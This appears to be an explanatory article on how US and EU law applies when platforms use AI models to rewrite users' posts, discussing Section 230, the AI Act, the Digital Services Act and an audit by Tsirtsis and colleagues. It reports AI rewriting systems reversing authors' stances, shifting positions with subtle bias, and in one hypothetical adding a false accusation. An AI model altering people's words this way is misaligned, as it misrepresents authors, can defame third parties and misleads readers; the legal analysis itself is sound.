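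The court's example was hypothetical, but the 2024 system sometimes reversed an author's stance in a similar way. Under the court's test, a platform should keep its protection if it just deletes the phrase "only an idiot", but would probably lose it if its model adds a false accusation.

Softer wording can make a post legally riskier. US courts often treat an insult in a heated argument as opinion, which is not defamatory. Suppose a parent calls a head teacher "a total crook" in a row about uniforms, and a model changes this to "The head teacher has taken money from the uniform fund." The new sentence is calmer, but the model has added a factual claim that someone could prove false.

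If the author accepted a harmful sentence written by the model, the author would be responsible for it too. The platform could argue that it had only offered a tool and that the author chose to publish. That defence would be stronger than for an automatic rewrite, but the model would still have written the harmful words. No US court appears to have decided such a case.

Section 230 also protects platforms that restrict access to objectionable material in good faith. This might help a platform if an author sued it for deleting an insult, but it is harder to see how adding a concession the author never made could count as restricting access.

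### The argument that the rules leave a gap

All these rules are easier to apply to one badly altered post than to a slight bias across millions of them. Tsirtsis and colleagues, who found such biases in their audit, argue that EU law leaves "a severe accountability gap". They go through the rules that might apply:

- **Documentation:** companies that provide general-purpose AI models must record how they tested them, but it is unclear whether they have to test for shifts in stance.
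- **Systemic risk:** providers of the largest models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The researchers doubt that biased edits are serious enough to qualify.
- **Elections:** the AI Act has strict requirements for systems intended to influence votes, but a tool for improving posts has a different purpose.
- **Very large platforms:** under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess risks to freedom of expression and civic discourse. The researchers think a court might want evidence that biased edits actually cause such harm.

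The paper's argument is stronger for the AI Act than for the Digital Services Act, which covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. A very large platform that planned to rewrite posts automatically might therefore have to consider the risk of bias before anyone had proved harm. The paper also describes the AI Act as not yet in force, but the Act entered into force in August 2024 and Article 50 now applies.

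The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* goes further than the paper by Tsirtsis and colleagues, which accepts that the disclosure rule could cover a platform in some cases and mentions the marking rule in a footnote. Nobody seems to have published a reply to their argument. The Commission's guidelines address part of it by requiring marks on rewrites that change the meaning, but a mark doesn't show which way a post's position has shifted, and would look the same on a faithful rewrite as on one that made an opponent of gun control sound like a supporter.

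Tsirtsis and colleagues also doubt that the EU will enforce its existing rules. They cite a report that platforms have all withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to fund and work with an independent body that would give researchers access to data. Auditors of automatic rewriting would need that access to see both versions of each post, because the platform might be the only one with the originals.
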